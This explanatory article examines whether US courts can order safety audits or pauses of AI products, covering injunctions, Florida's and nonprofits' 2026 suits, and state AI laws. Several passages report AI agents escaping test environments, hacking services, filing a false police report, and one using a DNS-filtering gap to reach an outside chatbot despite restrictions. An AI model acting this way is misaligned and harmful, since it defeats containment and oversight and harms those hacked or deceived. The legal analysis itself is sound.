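# Can Courts Force Safety Audits or Pauses of AI Products?

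## The orders a court can make about a product's safety

Courts in the United States can order a company to warn people about a product, test it, change it or stop selling it. Such an order is an injunction: a court's command to do something or to stop doing it, which the court enforces with penalties. In 2026 Florida, other states and several nonprofit groups asked judges to use this power on companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from building new models without independent guardrails, and to keep minors off the chatbot, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. (A model is the trained software underneath a chatbot.)

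Requests like Florida's are unusual because statutes and agencies normally impose safety checks before sale. The law already requires very different things of pacemakers, cars and chatbots, so how much is left for a judge to do depends on the product.

### Approval, self-certification and neither

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Nearly all Class III medical devices, the riskiest category, also need FDA approval before sale. The FDA's *Medical Device Premarket Approval and Postmarket Inspections* defines these as devices that support or sustain life, are substantially important for preventing impairment of health, or carry a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The manufacturer must submit evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. If the FDA approves the device, the company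 holds what the agency's *PMA Approvals* calls "in effect, a private license" to market it. A Class III device that fails to meet these requirements is considered adulterated and cannot be marketed.

Many devices can be sold without premarket approval. A maker can often use the 510(k) route instead, by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* also describes a route called De Novo for some devices that have no such equivalent. When Congress introduced the system on May 28, 1976, makers of Class III devices already on sale could wait to apply until the agency issued a regulation requiring applications for their type of device, and they then had at least another 90 days.

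Carmakers certify their own cars, a system called self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes minimum safety standards, and the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet them. NHTSA does not issue approvals, stickers or certificates, but it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. Manufacturers do not even have to design vehicles so that the agency's test procedures will work on them, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a notice that also dealt with novel vehicles. NHTSA's handbook for manufacturers says that if a vehicle breaks a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the agency, owners and dealers and provide a remedy.

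The government checks a pacemaker before it is sold and a car afterward, but federal law sets requirements that both must meet. Federal law has no general approval requirement or safety standard for AI models.

President Donald Trump's order of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

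In practice, the government has been harsher than the text suggests. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, the rules on what may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals, to two Anthropic models. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic couldn't restrict access to US citizens only, so it shut the models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30. While they were in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps amount to licensing that is voluntary in name only.

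That label, from a think tank hostile to the administration, describes the pressure on developers well but is less accurate about the law. A developer that skipped the review would break no licensing rule, but it would risk receiving an export-control letter. Outsiders also cannot see what the review requires. Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's analysis, pointed out in October that the administration had still not published the framework, and his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists which models it covers among the unknowns.

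Safety audits also depend on companies' promises for now. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Duball described the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place a month later, by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

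Congress could change this. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious proposals in early December that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, but none of the three is law.

### How a lawsuit can put a condition on release

A pre-deployment requirement is a condition that a product must meet before it reaches users. The FDA imposes such conditions on a whole industry, while a court can impose one on a single company at several stages of a lawsuit.

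The earliest order a court can make is a preliminary injunction (called a temporary injunction in some states), which lasts while the case is pending. The judge acts before the facts have been finally decided, so the plaintiff has to meet a demanding test. In federal court, plaintiffs other than the federal government normally also have to post security, which is money to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Whether a nonprofit can afford to seek an injunction against a product worth billions of dollars could depend on the amount the judge sets.

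If the plaintiff wins at trial, the judge can issue a permanent injunction, which remains in force after the case ends. Either side can later ask the judge to change the order. This matters for AI because the technology may be quite different in two years.

Most lawsuits settle, and a settlement can become a consent decree, in which the judge enters the parties' agreed terms as a court order. Breaking those terms is then punishable like breaking any other order. In a 1986 case about promotions in Cleveland's fire department, the Supreme Court accepted that a consent decree may give broader relief than a court could have awarded after a trial. A company might therefore agree to outside testing that no judge would have ordered, in exchange for an end to the case.

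Or the company may change its conduct because it fears one of these outcomes. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is an example, though the pressure there came from the executive branch. Such a change is fast and cheap, but the company can reverse it the next month, and no judge can punish it for doing so.

### Orders that forbid and orders that require

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which the University of Iowa reproduces in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, requires an injunction to describe "the act or acts restrained or required." An injunction can restrain an act, such as offering a chatbot to anyone under 18, or require one, such as hiring an outside firm to test the chatbot by March. It is usually easier to tell whether a company has obeyed a ban than whether it has carried out a duty well, because the firm could test the chatbot by March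 but do it badly.

Good drafting can blur the line between a ban and a requirement to act. An order to "release no new model until an outside tester has passed it" is worded as a ban, but in practice it makes the company buy a test. Florida's demand for independent guardrails before new models is structured in much the same way.

Rule 65 also requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or another document. An order to "make the chatbot safe" would be too vague to be valid. An audit needs a standard, and where federal law supplies none, the order itself has to specify which failures count, how many are acceptable, and what kind of testing to use.

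The rule also says that an order binds only the parties, their officers, employees and agents, and others who actively work with them, provided that they have notice of it. An injunction against OpenAI would not stop Google from releasing its own products, whereas a drug statute applies to every drug maker.

### From a warning label to a full stop

Safety orders run from mild to drastic. The examples below are invented.

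| Order | What it might require of a chatbot company | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell parents that the chatbot may discuss self-harm | Sell and develop everything |
| Reporting | Send the state every known case in which a reply encouraged self-harm | Sell and develop everything |
| Audit after release | Pay an outside firm to test the current model twice a year | Sell while the auditor works |
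| Tests before release | Release no new model until it meets a stated pass mark | Sell existing models and train new ones |
| Stop to sales | Withdraw the chatbot until the company fixes a stated fault | Train new models |
| Stop to development | Train no new model until stated conditions hold | Sell existing models, unless the order covers those too |

The orders in the last two rows are what people mean by a pause. The ranking is rough because an order's scope can matter more than its type. An order to stop sales only to children under 13 may cost a company less than an order to test every model it makes.

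The big step in the table is from audits after release to tests before it. During an audit of a product already on sale, users bear the risk that something is wrong with it. If release has to wait for a test, the company bears the cost of the delay, even when the test finds nothing wrong. The burden of proof also shifts from the plaintiff, who in an ordinary lawsuit has to show that the product is dangerous, to the company, which has to show each time that it is safe enough, roughly as a drug maker does for the FDA.

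### Who can ask, and what happens to a company that disobeys

People injured by a product can sue, though most seek money rather than an injunction. To get an injunction in federal court, they need standing to seek one, which means a sufficient personal stake. They must show a real threat of future harm, because a past injury alone is not enough. Standing is harder for nonprofits to establish because they must show an injury to themselves or their members, and concern about a technology does not count.

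State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, have an easier time getting such orders. Consumer-protection statutes, which prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices, usually let them ask a court, on the public's behalf, to stop the practice. They can also sue over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. In the classic cases, a court orders whoever is responsible to clear a blocked road or clean up a polluted river. Treating a chatbot as a nuisance is a much newer idea. Federal agencies can also go to court, but only under the statutes they enforce, and no agency enforces a general safety statute for AI models.

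A court can enforce any of these orders through contempt, its power to punish disobedience. Civil contempt pressures the company to comply, for example with a fine that grows every day until it does, while criminal contempt punishes the company for what it has already done. Federal courts can also use Rule 70 when a party ignores a judgment that requires a specific act. The rule lets the court appoint someone else to perform the act at the party's expense, so a judge could appoint an auditor if a company refused to hire one. The auditor would still need access to the company's systems, so the daily fine would probably be the main way to secure compliance.

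### One imaginary case

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot called Wren and advertises it as safe for teenagers. Several teenagers hurt themselves after Wren's replies encouraged self-harm. The state's attorney general sues, alleging deceptive advertising and a public nuisance, and asks for a preliminary injunction that would bar the company from letting minors use Wren and from releasing a new Wren model without outside testing. A federal court hears the case.

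The state's expert got harmful replies in one test conversation out of twenty, the company's expert got them in one out of five thousand, and the judge can't tell which test was fair. This is the first point at which an audit can enter the case, because the judge can appoint a special master, a person who carries out part of the court's work. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, explains that masters can receive evidence, hold hearings, take testimony and write reports for the judge. *FRCP Rule 53*, as published by the Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals, requires that the parties consent or that the job fit one of a few descriptions, such as a pretrial matter that no available judge can handle effectively and in time. The master must also have no tie to the parties that would disqualify a judge, a stricter standard of independence than an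 auditor hired by the company can meet.

The master, a computer scientist, runs a third set of tests and reports that the state's number is closer. The judge bars minors from Wren during the case but declines to block new models. With a bad report now on the record, the company hires its own auditor to show that it has fixed the fault. This is the second way a case can lead to an audit, without the court ordering one.

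Eight months later the two sides settle, and the judge enters a consent decree. For five years an outside firm will test each new Wren model before release, using conversations and a pass mark specified in the decree. The decree also names a monitor, an outside person who checks whether the company is keeping to the terms and reports to the court. A special master can do the monitor's job as well. An older Federal Judicial Center guide to scientific evidence lists framing and monitoring remedial decrees among the uses of masters. OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 53* requires the appointing order to state any investigation or enforcement duties and how the master will be paid. Without a settlement, the judge could have put similar terms into a permanent injunction after a trial, but would have had to set the pass mark without the company's agreement.

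In the second year the monitor reports that the company has changed Wren's behavior without any test. The company replies that the change was an update and that the decree covers only a "new model." The attorney general asks the judge to hold the company in contempt. If the decree defines a new model as any change to the trained software, the fines start. If the decree doesn't define the term, the company will probably avoid them, because courts are reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an order that a reasonable person could read two ways.

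## The case for court-ordered audits and pauses of AI

The attorney general in the Wren example wanted outsiders to test one company's chatbot. Real plaintiffs went further in 2026. Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models until an independent party supplies safeguards, and eight other states want to restrict models that can improve themselves. Four nonprofits want to stop five companies from building anything more capable than what they have now.

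Florida's case came first, but all the plaintiffs start from the fact that no federal agency has to approve an AI model before people use it. They add that the companies admit they can't fully control what they build, and that the products have already done harm. Laws against deception, unfairness and nuisance apply to AI companies as they do to anyone else, so on this view a judge can step in now.

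### Florida's complaint

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the Highlands County circuit court on June 1, 2026. Much of the case in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is about advertising. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default," but Florida alleges that the chatbot has encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and addicted minors, and that OpenAI knew of the danger.

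The main statute is Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Under the act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Florida also alleges negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance, for ten counts in all.

Several of those counts depend on claims about testing. Florida claims that OpenAI failed to test ChatGPT adequately, and that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review, although the company's own scientists had urged caution. For the design-defect count, the state has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Its proposed alternatives include doing the safety testing that OpenAI's scientists recommended and keeping the company's safety research teams. It is unusual to call these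 practices a design, but if a court accepted the idea, an inadequately tested model could count as a defective product, and an order to test it would be an obvious remedy.

In June, Florida asked the court to make OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, start warning about them, and stop collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting their consent. It also sought damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Florida did not specifically request an audit or a halt to new models, but it did ask for any other relief the court thinks appropriate.

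The case then spent the summer in federal court, where OpenAI had moved it. Florida had tried to prevent this by disclaiming any federal claim in its complaint and citing the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law, only to show what counts as unfair under Florida's own statute. In July, the state asked the federal court to send the case back and called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous," according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

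The federal judge agreed with Florida that the case belonged in state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10 that the judge held that the court had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims that rest on a breach of federal law, and that complete preemption did not apply. Complete preemption is a rare doctrine under which a federal statute displaces state law so thoroughly that a court treats the state claim as a federal one. OpenAI can still argue ordinary preemption as a defense. The dispute over which court should hear the case took more than three months.

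### "Tie them to the mast"

On September 28, Florida asked the Highlands County judge for a temporary injunction and expanded its demands. Stan reported that, besides the limits on new models and on minors, the state wanted the court to restrict ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

The June complaint was largely about what ChatGPT tells its users, but in the motion Florida relied on what OpenAI's agents had done by themselves. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or visiting websites. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Florida also cited an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian health statistics portal.

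These incidents matter to the request because an agent that breaks out during testing can do damage before the company has released anything. A chatbot's bad advice to teenagers is a reason to fix it or keep teenagers away from it, but a weaker reason to stop work on its successor. Florida also pointed to a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, noted that most of those investigated so far had caused no known real-world harm, so the total is a better measure of how often models misbehave than of how much damage they do.

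In its boldest argument, Florida said its motion against OpenAI was rare because the defendants had publicly endorsed what the state sought. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," it wrote, alluding to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Uthmeier said that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

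According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown and had warned that companies lack adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. In court, such statements could spare Florida some of the dispute between experts over whether the danger is real. They also make it awkward for OpenAI to claim that any slowdown would be intolerable.

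Altman, though, had endorsed a slowdown by everyone. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered the motion by offering to work with Florida on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company." This reply is convenient for OpenAI, but it is fair, because a company can sincerely want limits on the whole industry and still object to being the only one that has to follow them.

The motion also raises a drafting problem, because an audit needs a standard. Stan describes the condition on new models as "independent safety guardrails," and Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* uses the phrase "third-party guardrails." Neither phrase specifies who would check a model or what tests it would have to pass.

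The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records cited in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story.

### A freeze on five companies at once

The nonprofits' suit avoids the objection about singling out one company because it names five. On November 12, 2026, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

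Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July break-in. It alleges that hundreds of agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and that the company took days to notice. It then describes an AI agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Based on these incidents, it argues that the developers do not understand their own systems, cannot reliably control them, and keep making them more powerful anyway. It adds that today's models are the least capable these companies will ever have.

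Much of the remaining support comes from the defendants' own statements. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Both remarks are forecasts, and a judge may not give much weight to Altman's, an offhand line from eleven years ago.

A filing for investors that same week may help the nonprofits more. In it, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI accident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. Courts usually prefer to make a wrongdoer pay after a harm rather than prevent it, but that makes little sense if nobody could pay. Lawyers help companies write these warnings, which makes this one harder to dismiss, although securities lawyers also tend to list every risk they can think of.

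The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. California courts let plaintiffs borrow from other laws to show that a practice is unlawful. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits name five such practices:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
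- developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The item on hacking is the easiest to prove, because the hacking has already happened and its victims can testify. The item on general intelligence is the hardest, because it would make a research goal unlawful before anyone has reached it.

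Public nuisance links the five. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including computer systems. The theory suits plaintiffs who want a halt rather than money, and the nonprofits rely on future harm as well as past incidents. To establish standing, they also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat, because a private plaintiff under this statute must have lost money or property.

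According to the commentator Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the nonprofits ask for two prohibitions. The first would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced one as of November 12, 2026. The second would bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research aimed at more capable AI. The companies could keep selling chatbots already on the market.

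A cap on capability is a pure pause, unlike an audit. Under Florida's proposal, a developer could in principle satisfy an outside checker and carry on, but a cap gives the developer no test to pass. A cap also requires a measure of capability, and models do not improve evenly. If a new model is better at coding than the old one but worse at biology, the order would have to specify whether it counts as "more capable," and any company close to the limit would dispute the answer.

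Hetzscholdt finds the nonprofits' evidence of control problems substantial but their case for this particular injunction much weaker. He argues that they tend to treat incomplete understanding as an inability to control, though society manages the risks of aircraft and medicines without being able to predict them with complete certainty. The comparison is persuasive, but it also helps the nonprofits, because regulators decide whether the remaining risk from aircraft and medicines is acceptable, and no regulator does this for AI models.

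### The eight states

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts, encouraged by judgments that other states had won against Meta. They allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal reported that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

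This request falls between Florida's and the nonprofits'. It would restrict only one kind of development, and the restriction would lift if OpenAI showed alignment. Alignment means that a system reliably pursues what people intend it to, and researchers have no accepted test that would prove it for a powerful model. If the order demanded proof, OpenAI might never be able to supply it, and the restriction would become an indefinite ban. If the order required only good results on a named set of tests, OpenAI could comply, but "aligned" would then mean only that the system had passed those tests.

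"Self-improving" is hard to define as well. Programmers at AI companies use AI models to write code, some of which goes into building the next model. The states presumably don't mean to ban that, so they would have to define how much of the work a person must still do.

The remedy is also only loosely connected to the injury. The harms the state plaintiffs describe involve conversations with ChatGPT, while the restriction concerns how OpenAI builds later systems. A judge could find every allegation about self-harm true and still see no reason to regulate AI self-improvement.

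### What injured users ask for

The clearest request for an audit is in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In their original complaint, they ask for damages and an injunction. The injunction would require OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents controls, end conversations about methods of suicide, and refuse such questions in a way that users can't get around. It would also require the company to submit to quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor.

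This demand is more modest than the states' and easier to picture. The monitor would check OpenAI against the other terms of the injunction, which supply the standard that Florida's "guardrails" lack. But because the audits would only check whether OpenAI is doing what the order requires, they would not reveal a danger that the Raines' lawyers had not thought of. They also would not delay the release of a new model.

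Other private plaintiffs ask for product changes but not for an auditor. In a suit over sexual images that users made with Grok, the chatbot of SpaceX's AI business, the plaintiffs want more effective guardrails as well as money (Michigan Public, 2026).

One private plaintiff has already won an emergency order. A woman suing as Jane Doe said that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. Her April 10 request for a temporary restraining order (a short emergency injunction), *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), asked the San Francisco court to make OpenAI keep him off its products and make sure he had not opened new accounts. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked,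 Judge Says* (2026).

A court issued an order about an AI product within three days, but the order covered only one account, which OpenAI had already suspended, and placed almost no burden on the company. Florida's motion, which could burden OpenAI heavily, was still undecided more than six weeks after the state filed it.

### Why go to a judge

The nonprofits argue most forcefully that courts should act because AI has no regulator. They write that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable, and that none has the right to regulate itself when its products are so dangerous. The second claim goes a little too far, since carmakers certify their own cars, but they certify them to federal standards, while AI developers certify their own products without such standards.

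Old, general laws appeal to plaintiffs because they are already in force. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, said in 2023 that existing laws contain no exemption for AI. Florida's complaint applies that idea, and none of its counts depends on a statute about AI. OpenAI may argue that free-speech protections or federal law block some of these claims, but it can't get them dismissed merely because legislators never had chatbots in mind.

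A drawback of general laws is that they don't specify what a developer must test, as an AI statute could. The Florida act only requires judges to prevent unfairness and deception, so the plaintiffs have to supply the technical details themselves, and so far they have done so unevenly.

Lawsuits can also reveal facts that companies would rather keep private. In discovery, the pretrial stage when each side must hand over relevant evidence, a plaintiff can demand internal emails, test results and safety reviews. This could matter a great deal for AI because outsiders mostly learn about a model's failures when its developer chooses to publish them.

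The Florida Attorney General has already used evidence from another case against OpenAI. When Elon Musk's suit against the company went to trial in the spring of 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, had to read from his personal diary to the jury. Less than a month later, Florida quoted the diary in its own complaint, including a 2017 line that "making the money for us sounds great and all." The diary supports Florida's account of OpenAI's motives but provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT is safe. For that, the state will need the records of safety reviews, which it can demand only if its case continues long enough.

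In discovery, unlike in an audit, lawyers choose what to look for, and they look for what helps their side. Confidentiality orders often keep the results from the public until trial. Still, a developer that expects opposing lawyers to read its test reports has a reason to run the tests properly, though it also has a reason to put less in writing.

### Did the lawsuits cause OpenAI's pause?

If the threat of a court order were enough to make a company stop, plaintiffs could get what they want without winning. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 looks at first like an example, because Florida had sued in June and asked for a halt in September.

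Some accounts suggest that Florida's filing led OpenAI to pause training. Claims Journal reported that, after the filing, Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models. Bot Mutiny's retelling says instead that OpenAI paused "after Florida's filing," which reverses the order of events.

OpenAI had already paused frontier model training by then. On September 20, an agent working on an information-retrieval task in a restricted training environment tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot outside the environment. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. These details come from a Beijing business newspaper's summary of OpenAI's report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*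 (2026).

OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, three days before Florida's motion, and gave the escape as its reason, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The motion cannot have caused the pause, because the pause began eight days earlier.

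The June complaint is harder to rule out as a cause, because it came almost sixteen weeks before the pause. A company being sued by a state over safety has one more reason to be careful, and would be unlikely to credit the plaintiff. But the pause does not closely match the complaint. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It left ChatGPT, the product Florida had sued over, available to the public as before. In June the state had not asked for any halt to training.

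Other pressures better explain OpenAI's shift toward a pause. It had already paused some work for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that it had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that all the leading developers had signed a public letter about "pacing" the technology, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. By September 11, Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connected that shift to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about agents breaking out of test environments.

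On the day Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it was delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI attributed the decision to its researchers' concerns, and only the date connects the delay to the motion.

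The best evidence suggests that a technical failure caused the September pause and that litigation was at most a background worry. The plaintiffs can still use the pause in their argument. It showed that OpenAI can stop training its best models without shutting down ChatGPT, so the company could obey an order to do the same. OpenAI also set its own terms for restarting. Beaumont reported that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," and it resumed within days. The kind of order Florida wants would require more than OpenAI's own confidence in its safeguards.

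On September 18, two days before the pause began, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Companies that arrange a joint pause risk more suits of this kind, but they would not need an agreement if a judge ordered each of them to stop.

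## The case for relying on regulators or on damages instead

A judge who ordered five companies to stop building stronger AI would be setting policy for an industry, which is usually a job for legislatures and the agencies they create. Many people who want tighter control of AI would leave it to them. Others would let companies build what they like and make them pay heavy damages for any harm. Both groups can accept all of Florida's claims about ChatGPT and still think an injunction is the wrong remedy.

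### Fuller's spider web

The best-known argument for keeping such questions away from judges comes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In court, the people a decision affects take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who has to listen. Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that this kind of participation would be pointless for "polycentric" (many-centered) tasks, in which each part of the decision changes the right answer for the other parts.

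One of Fuller's examples is a will in which a wealthy woman left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which painting. If the National Gallery gets the Renoir, it may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows, so its lawyer can't sensibly argue about any one picture alone. Fuller compared such a problem to a spider web, where pulling one strand changes the tension everywhere, and pulling twice as hard may snap a strand and produce a different pattern of tension.

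His railway example is closer to a safety order. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings are like it, the railway now has reason to build underpasses along the whole line, and blasting accidents during construction might kill more people than the crossings would have. The injured plaintiff and the railway can't present all of these effects to the judge in a suit about one accident.

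A pass mark for chatbots could go wrong in the same way, harming users who are not parties to the case. Suppose a judge sets a very strict limit on harmful replies about suicide. The company might meet it by making the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, which would also turn away people looking for help. If the company needs six months to retrain the new model, users spend those months with the old one, which may be worse.

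Fuller did not think this ruled out every difficult case. He found polycentric elements in almost all lawsuits and called the distinction a matter of degree. The order that locked an alleged stalker out of ChatGPT affected hardly anyone else, while a cap on what five companies may build would affect nearly everyone who uses or competes with their products. The quarterly audits that the Raines want would be among the easier orders for a court, because an audit by itself doesn't change the product.

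Fuller saw only two good ways to handle heavily polycentric problems: management by someone in charge, which is roughly what an agency does, and contract. A consent decree is largely a contract, because the state and the company bargain over the tests, and either can trade a stricter pass mark for a longer deadline. Fuller's objection to courts handling such problems is therefore much stronger against an audit that a judge designs after a trial than against one that the parties negotiate, although users and rival companies have no say in either.

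In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), the lawyer and political scientist Donald Horowitz distinguished historical facts, which are what happened between the parties, from social facts, which are the recurring patterns of behavior on which a policy depends. Trials are designed to establish historical facts. A jury in the Raines' case could learn in detail what ChatGPT told one boy, but a rule for all users depends on how often the chatbot gives such replies and whether a restriction would prevent more deaths than it causes.

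Horowitz also warned that the person who sues may not be typical of the people the ruling will affect. Lawyers look for the case with the most shocking facts, and a judge sees only the cases that lawyers bring. An agency can collect data from every developer and revise its rule if it works poorly, whereas a judge usually has to wait for one of the parties to return to court and complain.

This is a more defensible version of OpenAI's reply to Florida, that rules should cover the whole industry. OpenAI has gone further in principle. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as believing that the world may at some point need to pace the rate of AI advancement. Mowshowitz adds that pacing will take cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments, and that someone has to prepare for it. A county judge in Florida can do very little to prepare for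 that cooperation or bring it about.

### What three states require

Legislatures have begun to regulate AI safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, their own plan for managing catastrophic risks. It also gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows only 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither state requires an independent audit.

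Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, which includes audit rules for AI developers, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its audit rules apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
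|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Who can seek civil penalties in court | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private lawsuits under the act | Employees can sue over retaliation | Barred | Barred |

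Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, specifies many details that Florida's request for "guardrails" leaves open. The auditor and the developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read those documents on the premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

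The auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, which mostly means whether it wrote a plan and followed it. A developer with a weak plan could pass. The plan need only cover catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This definition leaves out a chatbot that encourages teenagers, one at a time, to hurt themselves, which is the kind of harm that most of Florida's June complaint concerns.

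The act also does not let Illinois hold back a model because an audit went badly. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

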